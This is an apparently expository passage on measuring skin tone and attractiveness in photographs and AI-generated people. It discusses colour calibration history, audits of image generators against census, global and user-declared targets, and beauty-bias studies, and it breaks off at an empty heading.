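Software that estimates skin tone from uncorrected photographs can be very inaccurate. Weir and colleagues calculated the individual typology angle (ITA) from close-up photographs of skin they had also measured with a colorimeter. Agreement between the photographic and colorimeter values ranged from 0.00 to 0.19, depending on the lighting and on whether the lens touched the skin.

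Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2026), in *Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions*, used the ITA to sort 920 images of skin into Fitzpatrick types. The results matched dermatologists' labels for 22.9% of the images, while always choosing the most common type would have matched 51.3%. The low accuracy is partly because Fitzpatrick types don't describe colour, but lighting also caused some of the errors. In one image, the method classified type I skin in shadow as type V, and in another, bright light made type V skin look like type I.

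How skin looks in a photograph depends on the equipment as well as the light. According to *Shirley Cards*, an episode of the podcast 99% Invisible, Kodak used to send photo labs a printed portrait of a woman along with its negative. Technicians printed the negative and adjusted their machines until the colours matched Kodak's print. The first model was Shirley Page, and people called the portraits Shirley cards even after Kodak began using other women. For years all the women were white, so labs set their printers for white skin. The media scholar Lorna Roth told 99% Invisible that some cards were labelled "the normal".

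Revista ZUM's *A Matter of Skin* (2016) describes a man who bought a Kodak processing machine and couldn't find a setting that worked for dark skin. Dark skin came out muddy or ashen, or so black that only the eyes and teeth showed any detail. Roth (2009), in *Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm*, also found a bias towards light skin in film chemistry and digital camera design, so the calibration cards were only part of the cause. Kodak improved its film after makers of chocolate and wooden furniture complained about how it rendered brown, and in the mid-1990s it issued a card showing a black, a white and an Asian woman.

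A technician who matched a Shirley card had made an accurate print by that standard, but the standard included only one kind of skin. Sarah Lewis, a Harvard art historian, calls photography "a technology of subjective decisions", and choosing a reference card is one of them. Companies have since built cameras tuned for a wider range of skin, and *Technical Responses To Critique* (Bhattacharjee and Ribes, 2025) studies these cameras as a response to such criticism. New reference cards need checking too. In *Improving Image Equity*, Borek compared printed charts, including ones based on the Monk scale, with measurements of real skin and found limitations in how well the charts represented it.

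An accurate picture of someone's skin may not be the one people like best. Robert Hunt, a colour scientist who worked for Kodak, treated reproducing colours accurately and reproducing them as people prefer as separate aims. He noted that viewers tend to like pale people to look more suntanned in photographs than they are. Groups can also want opposite changes, as the European and Chinese men in Zhan and colleagues' experiment did. A developer who asks users which of two portraits looks better is therefore measuring preference rather than accuracy, and might move the default in opposite directions depending on the users.

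### Skin that never existed

The brightness of skin in a photograph is roughly the amount of light falling on the skin multiplied by the fraction that the skin reflects. Skin that reflects 30% of 100 units of light sends 30 units to the camera, and so does skin that reflects 50% of 60 units. The pixels alone can't show whether the picture is of a darker person in bright light or a lighter person in dim light.

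If a photograph shows a real person, we could check an estimate of their skin tone by measuring their skin. We can't do this for a generated person. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) used simulated images of skin with a known amount of melanin, the main skin pigment, so each method could be checked against a correct answer. But when an image generator draws a face from the words "a person", nobody has specified an amount of melanin, so there is no such answer to check against.

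Thong and colleagues distinguish *apparent* skin colour, the colour in the image, from *true* skin colour, the colour the skin has apart from lighting and other outside influences. Anyone with the file can measure a generated face's apparent colour. Its "true" colour can only mean the colour skin would need to be to look that way in the light the picture seems to show.

We can often make a good guess at how the lighting in an image affects the colour of someone's skin. If a generated woman is standing beside a white wall that looks orange, the light is probably orange, and her skin should look less orange by day. Balestri automated this reasoning by treating the brightest pixels outside the face as white and correcting the whole image's colours to match. This is sensible, but if the brightest thing in the background is a cream wall, the program will also remove some yellow from the woman's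 face. For skin with an L* above 50, less yellow means a higher ITA, so she would count as lighter than she should.

Make-up also makes skin colour hard to measure. Balestri's program excluded the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, but it couldn't exclude blush on the cheeks. The generators often drew women with blush, and Balestri thinks this may partly explain why the women's skin measured darker than the men's. A real woman could remove the blush before being measured, but it isn't clear that a generated woman has any skin colour underneath it.

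Some generated images may not even allow a best guess at skin tone. Generated images don't have to follow the laws of optics, so a generator may light a face from the left and the room behind it from the right. If no possible lighting fits the whole picture, different assumptions about the lighting will give different skin tones, and nothing in the picture makes one of them correct.

Studies that test software on generated faces have the same limitation. *Beyond Fitzpatrick* (Ulrich, Zink and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that calculates the ITA on 3D body scans and AI-generated images, and reported high agreement with Monk classifications. For the generated images, this agreement can show that the two methods classify a picture the same way, but not that either would classify a real person's skin correctly.

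### "Lighter" and "too light"

Researchers can measure how light the skin in a set of pictures is without relying on anyone's opinion of the pictures. "The skin in these pictures has an average L* of 66" and "The skin in this set is lighter on average than the skin in that one" are both plain measurements, provided that the researcher explains which pixels counted as skin and whether the program corrected the colours.

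Whether one set of faces is lighter than another can depend on how the sets are summarized. Suppose that half the faces in set A have a lightness (L*) of 75 and half have 35, while every face in set B has 53. Set A is lighter on average, at 55, but half of its faces are darker than any face in set B, so someone looking for dark-skinned people would do better with set A. If two sets are each ranked from lightest to darkest, and every face in one is lighter than the face at the same rank in the other, then the first set is lighter by any reasonable summary.

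Lighter pixels in set A don't necessarily mean that the people have lighter skin, because the lighting might just be brighter. An average gap of three points could easily arise because more of the images in A show people in sunshine. But if one set consisted almost entirely of tones 1 to 3 on the Monk scale and the other of tones 8 to 10, lighting would be a poor explanation, especially if the backgrounds looked alike.

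Comparing generated people with a real population is harder still. A colorimeter survey might find that a country's people have an average L* of 55, while a generator's pictures of them average 62. We couldn't conclude that the generator makes them seven points too light, because a change of camera alone can shift the result by 20 points. A fairer test would be to photograph a random sample of the population and analyze those photographs with the same software as the generated pictures. Even then, the two sets of pictures might differ in lighting or make-up.

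Judging that a set of images is too light requires a norm as well as a measurement. Suppose Ann wants equal shares of each skin tone and Ben wants the images to match the population. They could agree on the tone of every face in a set and still disagree about whether the set is too light. Ben could use a better colorimeter to learn more about the population's skin tones, but not to show Ann that she should adopt his standard.

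## Audits of skin tone in generated people

Researchers have generated more than 100,000 pictures of people to find out which skin tones image generators produce. Counts of skin tones show bias only when auditors compare them with a baseline, such as another generator, a differently worded prompt, a census or a chosen target.

In an early audit from 2023, Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that the prompt "a person stealing" produced people with dark skin, although it mentioned no race. *Stable Bias*, a larger audit of the generator Stable Diffusion by Sasha Luccioni and colleagues from the same year, found persistent skews even when prompts did not indicate who should appear.

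### "A person" in two commercial generators

In Balestri's audit of Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, a classifier labelled 96.4% of the people white, with almost the same share for each generator. Balestri also measured the colour of their skin and matched it to the nearest Fitzpatrick type. By this measure, the two generators are very different. These are the results for the prompt "a person, photorealistic":

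| | Types I–II (light) | Types III–IV (medium) | Types V–VI (dark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 94.3% | 5.7% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | 28.4% | 71.0% | 0.4% |

Most of the people Gemini drew therefore had medium skin, even though the classifier called nearly all of them white. Blush may explain some of this, because Gemini drew a woman 99% of the time for this prompt. White people also vary in skin tone, so a generator can draw tanned people without drawing anyone who looks black or Asian.

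The two measures also conflict on individual pictures. Across all four prompts, the classifier labelled 38 of GPT Image's 1,600 people black, but the colour measurement put nobody in types V or VI and only about four people in type IV. At least 34 of the 38 must therefore have measured as type III or lighter. They may have been light-skinned black people, the colour correction may have lightened them, or the classifier may have been wrong. With Gemini, about 33 people measured as type V or VI, but the classifier labelled none of them black.

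*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested the same classifier on 40,000 generated faces whose prompts had specified a race, and it chose the correct category out of four about 80% of the time. Even if a fifth of Balestri's labels had wrongly classified someone as white, more than three quarters of the people would still be white.

Balestri's statistical tests show that Gemini's people had darker skin than GPT Image's, which is true whatever mix of people one thinks a generator should draw. Balestri also calls both generators biased, but doesn't say what population or ideal mix they depart from. The need for such a reference is easier to see when the numbers are less extreme than the 96.4% of people labelled white here.

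### Comparing one prompt with another

An audit can avoid relying on an outside population for comparison by changing a few words of the prompt and checking whether the people in the images change. Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, asked three commercial generators for ID-card portraits of people in 210 occupations. For each occupation, they asked for someone "from a high income family" and for someone from a low-income one. They also ran a stricter version of every prompt, requiring a plain background, a neutral expression and no make-up.

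This produced 2,515 usable portraits. A language model that can read images, GPT-5 mini, then gave each person a tone from 1 to 10 on the Monk scale. In a test on photographs of real people, its answers were off by 0.93 steps on average, while those of 60 human volunteers were off by 1.46. The table shows how many of the generated people had one of the five lighter tones:

| | High-income family | Low-income family |
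|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 100% | 83.7% |
| Grok 2 Image | 91.4% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5 Image mini | 97.9% | 59.7% |
| All three | 96.4% | 69.4% |

Gemini drew no one from a high-income family with a tone darker than 5. For GPT-5 Image mini, the average tone was 3.5 with the high-income wording and 5.1 with the low-income wording. The stricter prompts reduced the overall gap in the share of lighter tones from 33 percentage points to 21, but the gap between average tones shrank so little that the change could be due to chance.

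A developer can't use the makeup of a country to explain why its generator draws accountants from poor families with darker skin than accountants from rich ones. It can use that explanation when a critic complains that the generator draws too many light-skinned accountants, by replying that most accountants in its main market have light skin.

The developer could instead say that the gap is realistic. Maurya and colleagues cite a large body of research in which darker-skinned people earn and own less, including some that finds worse outcomes for the darker of two siblings. A generator that links wealth with light skin may therefore be reproducing a pattern found in many countries. Anyone who objects needs a norm, such as the view that pictures shouldn't pass on the results of discrimination. The objection also depends on the generators making this association, which the audit establishes.

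The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. GPT-5 mini processed the whole portrait, including the clothes, and may rate the same skin as darker on someone who looks poor, much as apparent race influenced the volunteers in Cook and colleagues' experiment. Maurya and colleagues tested the model only on real photographs, so they couldn't rule out this bias.

Their paper also says that dark-skinned people are starkly under-represented with every kind of prompt. Unlike the gap between prompts, this claim depends on a reference distribution, and the paper says it does not define an ideal one. With the low-income wording, 30.6% of the generated people had dark skin. That is less than it would be if all ten Monk tones appeared equally often, but more than in a mostly light-skinned country.

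Wei and colleagues used the same approach with emotions. They asked eight generators for "a photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing", then added words such as "happy" or "disgusted". With no emotion in the prompt, 49% of the people looked white and 8% looked black. Adding "disgusted" raised the white share to 81%, and adding "happy" raised the black share to 19%. Comparing the prompts shows that emotion words changed the apparent racial mix, even without demographic data on who feels each emotion.

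### The US census as a reference

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares the output of three generators with the US census. The researchers wrote 150 prompts, each asking for a person with a certain occupation, from a certain American place or with a certain surname. They chose these features because American courts and agencies have long treated some of them as possible signs of racial discrimination, for example when a bank refuses mortgages in particular neighbourhoods.

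Each generator produced 100 pictures per prompt, and a language model sorted the people in them into the census categories of white, black, Asian and Hispanic, with a fifth category for everyone else. Two members of the team checked 300 of the pictures. They agreed with each other slightly more often than with the model, and the Hispanic category was hard for both them and the model to apply.

The team then calculated D, the smallest fraction of the pictures that would have to change to match the census figures for the prompt. These are the averages:

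| | All prompts | Places | Occupations | Surnames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 0.310 | 0.299 | 0.330 | 0.302 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.312 | 0.325 | 0.313 | 0.299 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.452 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.523 |

All three generators tended to draw a smaller share of black people than the census reports. Imagen fell short of the census share for every prompt where that share was above 5%, including "a person from Baltimore". Compared with the census, Flux and Imagen tended to draw too many white people, and Stable Diffusion too few.

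Mucher and colleagues say their method works "without relying on implicit normative definitions of fairness". This claim has some merit, because the distance between a set of pictures and a census table is a fact about two lists of numbers, which even someone who thinks generators should ignore the census can accept. The researchers also say they do not advocate demographic accuracy, and they concede that using D to rank generators requires an assumption about which distribution is desirable.

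Using the US census as the baseline is itself a choice about what counts as a departure. A school official choosing among the three generators, with scores of 0.31, 0.31 and 0.45, will probably take the last as the worst. That ranking depends on the assumptions that generators should match a population rather than show groups equally, and that the population should be that of the United States. Mucher and colleagues make this norm explicit, which is better than leaving readers to guess it, but the scores still depend on it.

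The choice of reference country matters more for some prompts than for others. "A person from Baltimore" names an American city, so the accuracy of the images should be judged against American figures. Prompts that give only an occupation, such as "a person who works as a nail technician", or a surname, such as Kim or Charles, don't specify a country. Stable Diffusion drew many more Asian people than the US census would predict, but Mucher and colleagues point out that a worldwide reference would also contain many more. Some of its distance from the census on occupations and surnames might therefore disappear under a different reference. But it was also the furthest of the generators from the census on American places, so the choice of country can't fully explain the gap.

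The ranking also changes if we look at skin tone instead of race. Stable Diffusion had the darkest skin on average and the widest variety of tones, while Imagen had the lightest and most uniform. Of Imagen's 15,000 people, the language model classified only 172 as black, and only 40 had a skin lightness (L*) below 40. Even among people classified as black, average lightness was 50.1 for Imagen, 48.0 for Flux and 31.5 for Stable Diffusion. Lighting affects these values, as Mucher and colleagues acknowledge, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 20 points when all the pictures had to look like ID photographs. An official who cared about colorism might therefore choose Stable Diffusion, even though it came last on the census measure.

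### Global and regional populations

Wei and colleagues compared the same pictures with more than one population. They tested eight generators, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones, using 1,000 faces from each for the prompt that mentioned no emotion. They classified apparent race rather than skin tone, and put Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern people into one category called "Others" because neither software nor human raters could reliably distinguish these groups in the generated faces. Skin tone in that category ranges from very light to very dark, so the results provide little information about skin tone within it.

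Their first reference was the population of the world. No organisation publishes a worldwide count by race, so they built one from United Nations figures, mostly by assigning everyone in a region to one category. They counted all Europeans as white, for example, and everyone in sub-Saharan Africa as black. For the United States and Canada, they used census data. By this rough method, the world is about 11% white and 17% black. The table shows each generator's share of black people and its distance from the worldwide mix of races:

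| | Developed in | Black | D from the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteus | West | 0.9% | 0.81 |
| SANA | West | 0% | 0.72 |
| Flux Schnell | West | 8.8% | 0.24 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | West | 13.9% | 0.23 |
| Kolors | China | 0.3% | 0.74 |
| Hunyuan | China | 0.1% | 0.64 |
| Wan2.1 | China | 20.0% | 0.39 |
| Qwen | China | 20.1% | 0.23 |

A generator's origin doesn't help much in predicting the race of the people it draws. When generators were grouped by origin, the two groups had a similar average mix of races, but generators within each group differed greatly. Proteus, SANA and Kolors each drew white people more than 80% of the time.

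Flux and Stable Diffusion are nearly tied in this table, but in Mucher and colleagues' audit Stable Diffusion was much further than Flux from the US census. The comparison is imperfect because the two teams used different prompts, racial categories and versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5. Still, we would expect this pattern if Stable Diffusion's mix of people is a poor match for the United States but a better match for the world.

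Wei and colleagues then compared the Western generators with the populations of the United States and Europe, and the Chinese generators with the population of China. The surplus of white people in the Western generators' images shrank, and Flux and SANA came closer to the regional figures than to the global ones. A critic who expected SANA's images to match the world's population would therefore find them badly skewed, but would find them less so if the standard were Europe's population.

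About 90% of the people Hunyuan generated looked Asian. Nearly two thirds of its pictures would have to change to match the world's population, but the same output is close to accurate for China, where about 91% of people are Han Chinese. The other Chinese generators drew too few Asian people to match China's population. Writing the prompt in Chinese didn't bring any of the four much closer to that population, so a developer who wanted a local default couldn't rely on the prompt's language to produce one.

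Two other skews did not depend on the choice of population. Six of the eight generators drew one sex far more often than the other, and all eight drew too many people aged 20 to 39 and hardly any old people. The skew in sex appears whichever population is used because each is about half men and half women. The populations do differ in age, but in none of them is the share of people aged 20 to 39 close to the generators' average of 80%. Changing the reference population can reverse a verdict only if the generator's output falls between the references, as it often does for race.

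A generator can also come close to a reference for each feature separately but miss particular combinations. Wei and colleagues estimated that young black women, counting anyone under 40 as young, should make up 5.3% of the faces, by multiplying the worldwide shares of young people, women and black people:

0.627 × 0.497 × 0.169 ≈ 0.053.

Young black women made up an average of 1.3% of the people drawn by the eight generators, and four generators drew none. Stable Diffusion's shortage was not mainly due to a lack of black people, since 13.9% of the people it drew looked black but only 0.6% were young black women. The estimate that young black women are 5.3% of the world's population is probably too low, because multiplying the shares assumes that people are equally young everywhere, and the population of sub-Saharan Africa is much younger than the world's. The true shortage is therefore likely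 larger than Wei and colleagues report.

### Letting the user declare a target

If every verdict needs a target to compare against, an auditor can ask the user to choose one. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) built a system that does this. They want people to state the target openly so that others can inspect it, argue with it and check whether the pictures meet it. They don't claim to know the correct target themselves.

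The user of the system first declares a target, which can be equal shares, the makeup of an occupation in a particular country, or any other mix. If the target depends on statistics, a language model supplies them with sources and a confidence score. The language model then rewrites the prompt in several versions, such as "a doctor with light skin" and "a doctor with dark skin". The system divides the pictures among these versions according to the target, so a group with a 30% share would get 15 of 50 pictures. Finally, software estimates the skin tone of the generated people and compares the result with the target.

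To score the result, Nizam and Davis use the sum of the squared differences between the two distributions:

E = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the share of tone i in the pictures and qᵢ is its share in the target. A score of 0 means a perfect match.

Suppose that a generator's people are 70% light, 20% medium and 10% dark. If the target is 60% light, 25% medium and 15% dark, the error is

(0.70 − 0.60)² + (0.20 − 0.25)² + (0.10 − 0.15)² = 0.0100 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.015.

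The next table gives the error of the same pictures measured against this target and three others. All four targets are invented for illustration.

| Target (light / medium / dark) | Error | Light-skinned people | Dark-skinned people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0.207 | too many | too few |
| 60 / 25 / 15 | 0.015 | too many | too few |
| 25 / 50 / 25 | 0.315 | too many | too few |
| 80 / 15 / 5 | 0.015 | too few | too many |

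The error is 21 times larger for the third target than for the second, although the pictures are the same. The second and fourth targets give the same error, but the generator draws too many light-skinned people by the second target and too few by the fourth. Squaring the differences removes their sign, so an auditor who publishes only the error hides whether the generator draws too many or too few.

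The formula also does not account for the order of the tones. With the 60/25/15 target, a generator that draws 70% light, 15% medium and 15% dark has an error of 0.02, and so does one that draws 70% light, 25% medium and 5% dark. Only the second draws too few dark-skinned people. An audit meant to detect colorism should therefore publish the shares as well as the score.

A target also doesn't determine how large an error is acceptable. Smith and colleagues found that researchers commonly set a target and measure the distance from it without saying what distance would pass. They call this *target fairness*, and contrast it with *threshold fairness*, which adds a pass mark. One audit they describe checked whether generated workers were within five percentage points of American workforce statistics, and only 8 of 43 occupations were. A pass mark makes a standard enforceable, but the result still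 depends on the target. In the example above, a pass mark of 0.02 would approve the generator under two of the targets and reject it under the other two.

Nizam and Davis tested their system on 30 occupations, mainly with a version of Stable Diffusion. Without the system, the generator gave dark skin (types V and VI) to fewer than 2% of people in high-status jobs such as judge and surgeon, but to more than 48% in low-status jobs such as janitor and farm worker. When the target was equal shares of skin tones, the figure for high-status jobs rose to 30%. The average error across all occupations, measured using three groups of tones, fell from 0.129 to 0.030.

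Trying to make a generator more diverse can also make the error worse. When Nizam and Davis ran an earlier method called EntiGen on the same occupations, 78% of the people in high-status jobs came out with dark skin, and the average error rose to 0.378. They think this happened because captions in the training data often mention dark skin but rarely light skin, so asking for dark skin has a strong effect and asking for light skin has almost none. A critic who wanted equal thirds would have said that the generator favoured light skin in these jobs before the change and dark skin afterwards.

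A declared target isn't necessarily a good one. A developer could measure its current output, declare that as the target and report an error of zero. Nizam and Davis also recognise that someone could use the system to exclude a group on purpose. An open declaration would at least let others see what the user had asked for.

The system also needs a default. There are no suitable statistics for a vague prompt such as "a smiling person", and the user may not have chosen a target. In that case, Nizam and Davis give each of the six Fitzpatrick types an equal share. Most people who ask for a picture of a person will probably never open a settings menu, so whoever sets the default decides the mix of skin tones they see.

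### Which verdicts survive a change of reference

The generator in the worked example draws too few dark-skinned people by any target that sets their share above 10%, regardless of the split between light and medium skin. People who disagree about whether the right share is 15%, 25% or a third can therefore agree that the generator should draw more dark-skinned people, and disagree only about how many more.

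If a generator's share of dark-skinned people is below two targets, it is also below any compromise between them, because a weighted average of two targets lies between them. For example, giving equal weight to the 60/25/15 target and to equal thirds produces a target of about 24% dark-skinned people.

Only the fourth target in the table, with 5% dark-skinned people, reverses the verdict. That target might match the population of a real country, and a company that sold a generator only there could defend it as accurate. The target would be much harder to defend for a product people use worldwide.

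The audits of commercial systems can be read the same way. GPT Image 1.5 produced nobody in the two darkest Fitzpatrick types in 400 attempts at "a person". If the colour measurements were right, the true rate is probably below 0.75%, since a rate that high would produce no such pictures in 400 attempts only about 5% of the time. By the race classifier instead, 2.4% of its people across the four prompts looked black. Wei and colleagues put the black share of the world's population at 17%, which excludes the many dark-skinned people in South Asia. Equal shares would require even more dark-skinned people. GPT Image's share is therefore too low against any reference that anyone is likely to defend for a global product.

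It is less clear that Gemini draws too many light-skinned people. Its 28.4% for "a person" is above the 25% in one of the illustrative targets but below a third, so the answer depends on the target. Its 0.4% of dark-skinned people is too low by any of these standards. The evidence that GPT Image favours light skin is therefore strong, but the better-supported criticism of Gemini is that it draws too few dark-skinned people.

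Some generators don't show even this shortage. About 20% of the people drawn by Qwen and Wan2.1 looked black. That is slightly more than the worldwide share and far more than the share in China, but less than the 25% that equal shares of Wei and colleagues' four racial categories would require. Whether these generators draw too many black people or too few depends on which of these three shares one takes as the standard.

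## Audits of attractiveness in generated people

Auditors of attractiveness have to use the same raters or software to score both generated faces and photographs of real people, because no census records how attractive people are.

In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) audited the attractiveness of faces from 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026. They gave every generator the same prompts, which combined 14 racial, ethnic and national labels with two sexes and eight occupations. A typical prompt was for a Nigerian female doctor facing the camera. None of the prompts mentioned looks, so the attractiveness of the 51,300 resulting faces was the generators' default.

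### Generated faces compared with photographs

Three models scored the faces. Alvero and colleagues trained one on SCUT-FBP5500, a set of Asian and white faces that people in China had rated, and another on MEBeauty, a multi-ethnic set. The third model, SwinFace, learned from celebrity photographs with labels such as "attractive", and estimates how likely a face is to deserve that label. The same models scored 89,435 photographs of real people. The table gives the average gap in standard deviations. It also gives the chance that a random generated face would outscore a random photograph, if both sets of scores followed bell curves with the same spread:

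| Scorer | Gap over photographs | Chance of outscoring a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| SCUT | 1.23 | 81% |
| MEBeauty | 0.94 | 75% |
| SwinFace | 0.43 | 62% |

The percentages are only a rough guide, because the generated faces varied more than the photographs on SCUT and MEBeauty. Pooling 27 generators probably produced some of that variation, but the generators did produce images of some plain people as well as many attractive ones.

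The gap between generated and photographed faces depends heavily on which photographs the auditor uses. Almost four fifths of the comparison photographs came from one collection, FairFace. On SCUT, the generated faces scored 1.98 standard deviations higher than those in the Chicago Face Database, a set of standardized portraits, but only 0.06 higher than those in MEBeauty, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Someone who took the MEBeauty photographs as typical of humanity would conclude that the generators draw people of ordinary looks.

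Professional fashion models, a more demanding comparison, scored higher on average than the generated faces on both SCUT and MEBeauty. But 23% of the generated faces scored above the median fashion model, as did 37% of the faces from prompts that asked for a woman.

Human raters also found the generated faces more attractive than photographed ones. Alvero and colleagues had 550 American adults rate 1,374 of the images from 1 to 7. The raters saw only an oval crop of each face, without hair, clothes or background. The photographs averaged 3.10, and faces from each of the 23 generators with at least ten rated images averaged higher, by 0.34 points (Stable Diffusion 3) to 2.06 points (GPT Image 1.5). Sexual attraction doesn't seem to explain the difference, since men who were attracted to women also rated generated men 0.85 points above photographed men.

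*Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* reports that people judged AI-generated faces more attractive than real ones. It also cites a study in which computer-generated faces were rated less attractive than real ones, perhaps because they looked less realistic.

### Human and machine scores for newer releases

The scoring models and the human raters disagree about whether newer generators flatter people less. The machine column below averages the three scorers:

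| | Machine gap (standard deviations) | Human gap (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v6 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Midjourney v8 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1.15 | 2.06 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.65 | 1.81 |
| Nano Banana 2 | −0.01 | 0.62 |
| Grok Image | −0.22 | 0.59 |
| Nano Banana Pro | −0.52 | 0.37 |

Midjourney's gap more than halved between versions 6 and 8 on the machine scores but grew on the human ratings. A developer who tracked only the machine scores could report that the problem was nearly solved even though people still found the faces much better-looking than photographs. Alvero and colleagues suggest that scoring models trained on real photographs may not detect what makes newer synthetic faces appealing, but they did not test this.

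Across individual images, the machine scores correlated with the average human ratings at 0.48 for SCUT, 0.51 for SwinFace and 0.61 for MEBeauty. SCUT, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main measure, fell just short of their minimum of 0.50.

We can compare this with how well one person predicts a panel. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.3, as in the earlier worked example, then one person's ratings correlate with the average of 20 others at

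r = 0.3 / √(0.3 + 0.7/20) ≈ 0.52.

On that assumption, the scorers predict the American panel's ratings about as well as another American rater would. That may be good enough for averages over thousands of faces if the errors are random, but not if they are larger for some generators or racial groups. The results for newer releases suggest that the errors differ between generators. Alvero and colleagues therefore rely on the human ratings for claims about how attractive people find the faces, and use the machine scores mainly to compare groups and systems.

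### Agreement about which groups rank lowest

For all 27 generators, the machine scores on both SCUT and MEBeauty were higher on average for faces from prompts for white people than for faces from prompts for black or Nigerian people.

SCUT ranks white faces highest and MEBeauty ranks Korean faces highest, but all three scorers put Ethiopian, black and Nigerian faces in the bottom three places, with Nigerian faces last. The results are much less consistent for sex, since MEBeauty gives women far higher scores than men while SCUT gives men slightly higher ones.

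The top of the ranking changed with the standard of beauty, as a relativist would expect, but the bottom stayed the same. Alvero and colleagues compare this to fashion modelling, where people can keep undervaluing the same looks without agreeing on a single ideal. If the pattern is real, a group can be at a disadvantage under several standards even though nobody has established which is correct.

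The agreement among the three scorers may not generalize to all standards. None of them was trained specifically on ratings from Nigerians or Ethiopians, who might rank the groups differently. The three lowest labels also overlap, because most Nigerians and Ethiopians are black. A scorer that gave lower scores to black faces would put all three labels at the bottom, so the scorers may have agreed about one group rather than three.

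### Whether the scorers are to blame

The low scores could arise because the generators produce less attractive faces when the prompt asks for black people, or because the scorers rate black faces low however attractive they are.

To separate these explanations, Alvero and colleagues used the same scorers on photographs of real people. The table shows how far white faces outscored black ones, on each scorer's own scale:

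| Scorer | Photographs | Generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| SCUT | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| MEBeauty | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| SwinFace | 0.03 | 0.17 |

If a scorer took a fixed amount off every black face's score, the gap would be the same in both columns. The researchers also compared generated faces with photographs within each group. Generated faces gained more over photographs for white faces than for black faces, by 0.73 standard deviations on SCUT, 0.69 on MEBeauty and 0.45 on SwinFace. A fixed penalty can't explain this either, because it would lower the scores of photographs and generated faces equally.

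However, a scorer might be worse at detecting attractiveness in black faces. Suppose a generator makes both white and black people one point more attractive than they are in photographs. If the scorer measures the whole increase in white faces but only half of it in black ones, scores will rise by 1 and 0.5, and the generator will seem to make white people more attractive by a larger margin. Alvero and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't rule this out.

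SCUT is especially open to this objection. It was trained only on Asian and white faces, so its scores for black faces are extrapolations. MEBeauty's training set was more varied but had only 2,201 faces. Correlations between the three scorers were lowest for black faces, at 0.23 to 0.41. That makes the scores of individual black faces unreliable, although the group's average position was similar on all three.

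The researchers also adjusted for apparent age, skin lightness, facial fat, blur and 38 other attributes such as hair and make-up. After this adjustment, 77% of the gap between white and black faces remained on SCUT and 99% on MEBeauty. The gap disappeared on SwinFace, but the 38 attributes also came from SwinFace, so adjusting for them may have removed part of the attractiveness score itself.

The adjustment suggests that the scorers weren't just giving higher scores to lighter pixels. It doesn't show whether the remaining gap comes from the generators or the scorers, because a scorer that responded to a person's apparent race would also leave a gap.

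Alvero and colleagues plot average human ratings for six broad racial groups and describe the pattern as racially structured. The tests they report compare generated faces with photographs within each group, and generated faces were rated higher in all six. They don't report testing whether people ranked the groups in the same order as the scorers did, and the six groups don't separate Nigerians from other black people. The evidence for the full ordering therefore comes from the scorers.

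All the raters were also American, so even a matching order would only have confirmed the pattern under American standards. A more informative audit would have people in Lagos, Addis Ababa, Seoul and Chicago rate generated faces and photographs from every group. Raters in Lagos should be good at noticing attractiveness in Nigerian faces, so if they also found that generators flattered Nigerians less than white people, unfamiliarity with black faces would be a poor explanation.

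Comparisons within groups also suggest a norm that doesn't require ranking groups by beauty. A developer could aim to flatter every group equally, judging generated people against photographs of the same group. People who disagreed about whether Koreans or Germans were more attractive could still accept that aim. It would require raters or scorers that detected improvements equally well in each group, and a developer could meet it by making everyone much more attractive than the people in the photographs.

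### Attractiveness and good character

Another way to study looks is to use the generator's own pictures as the standard. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) asked two versions of Stable Diffusion for "attractive" and "unattractive" people of different races and sexes. Other prompts asked for people who were happy, intelligent, sociable or trustworthy, or the opposite, and some used no adjective. Together, the prompts produced 26,400 faces.

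Software converted each face into a list of numbers in such a way that similar faces have similar numbers. For each adjective, the researchers then calculated

L = (average distance from the "unattractive" faces) − (average distance from the "attractive" faces).

If faces of trustworthy women were on average 10 units from those of unattractive women and 8 units from those of attractive women, L would be 2. A positive value means the faces are closer to the attractive ones. Nearly all favourable adjectives had positive values, and nearly all unfavourable adjectives had negative values.

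This result doesn't depend on whether the "attractive" faces are really attractive. Someone who found those faces hideous could still confirm that the pictures of trustworthy people resembled them. But the resemblance might come from something other than beauty, such as smiles shared by the happy, sociable and attractive people. Doh and colleagues also concede that they had no human raters to check whether the attractive and unattractive faces matched anyone's standard.

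The very small p-values make the results look more certain than they are. Comparing 200 trustworthy faces with 200 attractive ones gives 40,000 distances, but these aren't independent, because they all come from the same 400 faces.

Faces generated from prompts with no adjective are the closest to a default. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, these faces were generally more similar to the unattractive faces. In version 3.5 Medium, on a general-purpose similarity measure, the women were more similar to the attractive faces but the men were not. On a measure designed for face recognition, white and black men were also slightly more similar to the attractive faces, but the shift was larger for women. People in the newer version also looked younger, and unhappy women tended to look older, less groomed and without make-up rather than just sad.

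The average machine gap over photographs in Alvero and colleagues' audit was 0.94 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.98 for 3.5 Medium, too small a difference to conclude that the newer version makes everyone look more attractive. The change that Doh and colleagues found mainly concerns women, and an average over both sexes could hide it.

### Asking for "ugly" features

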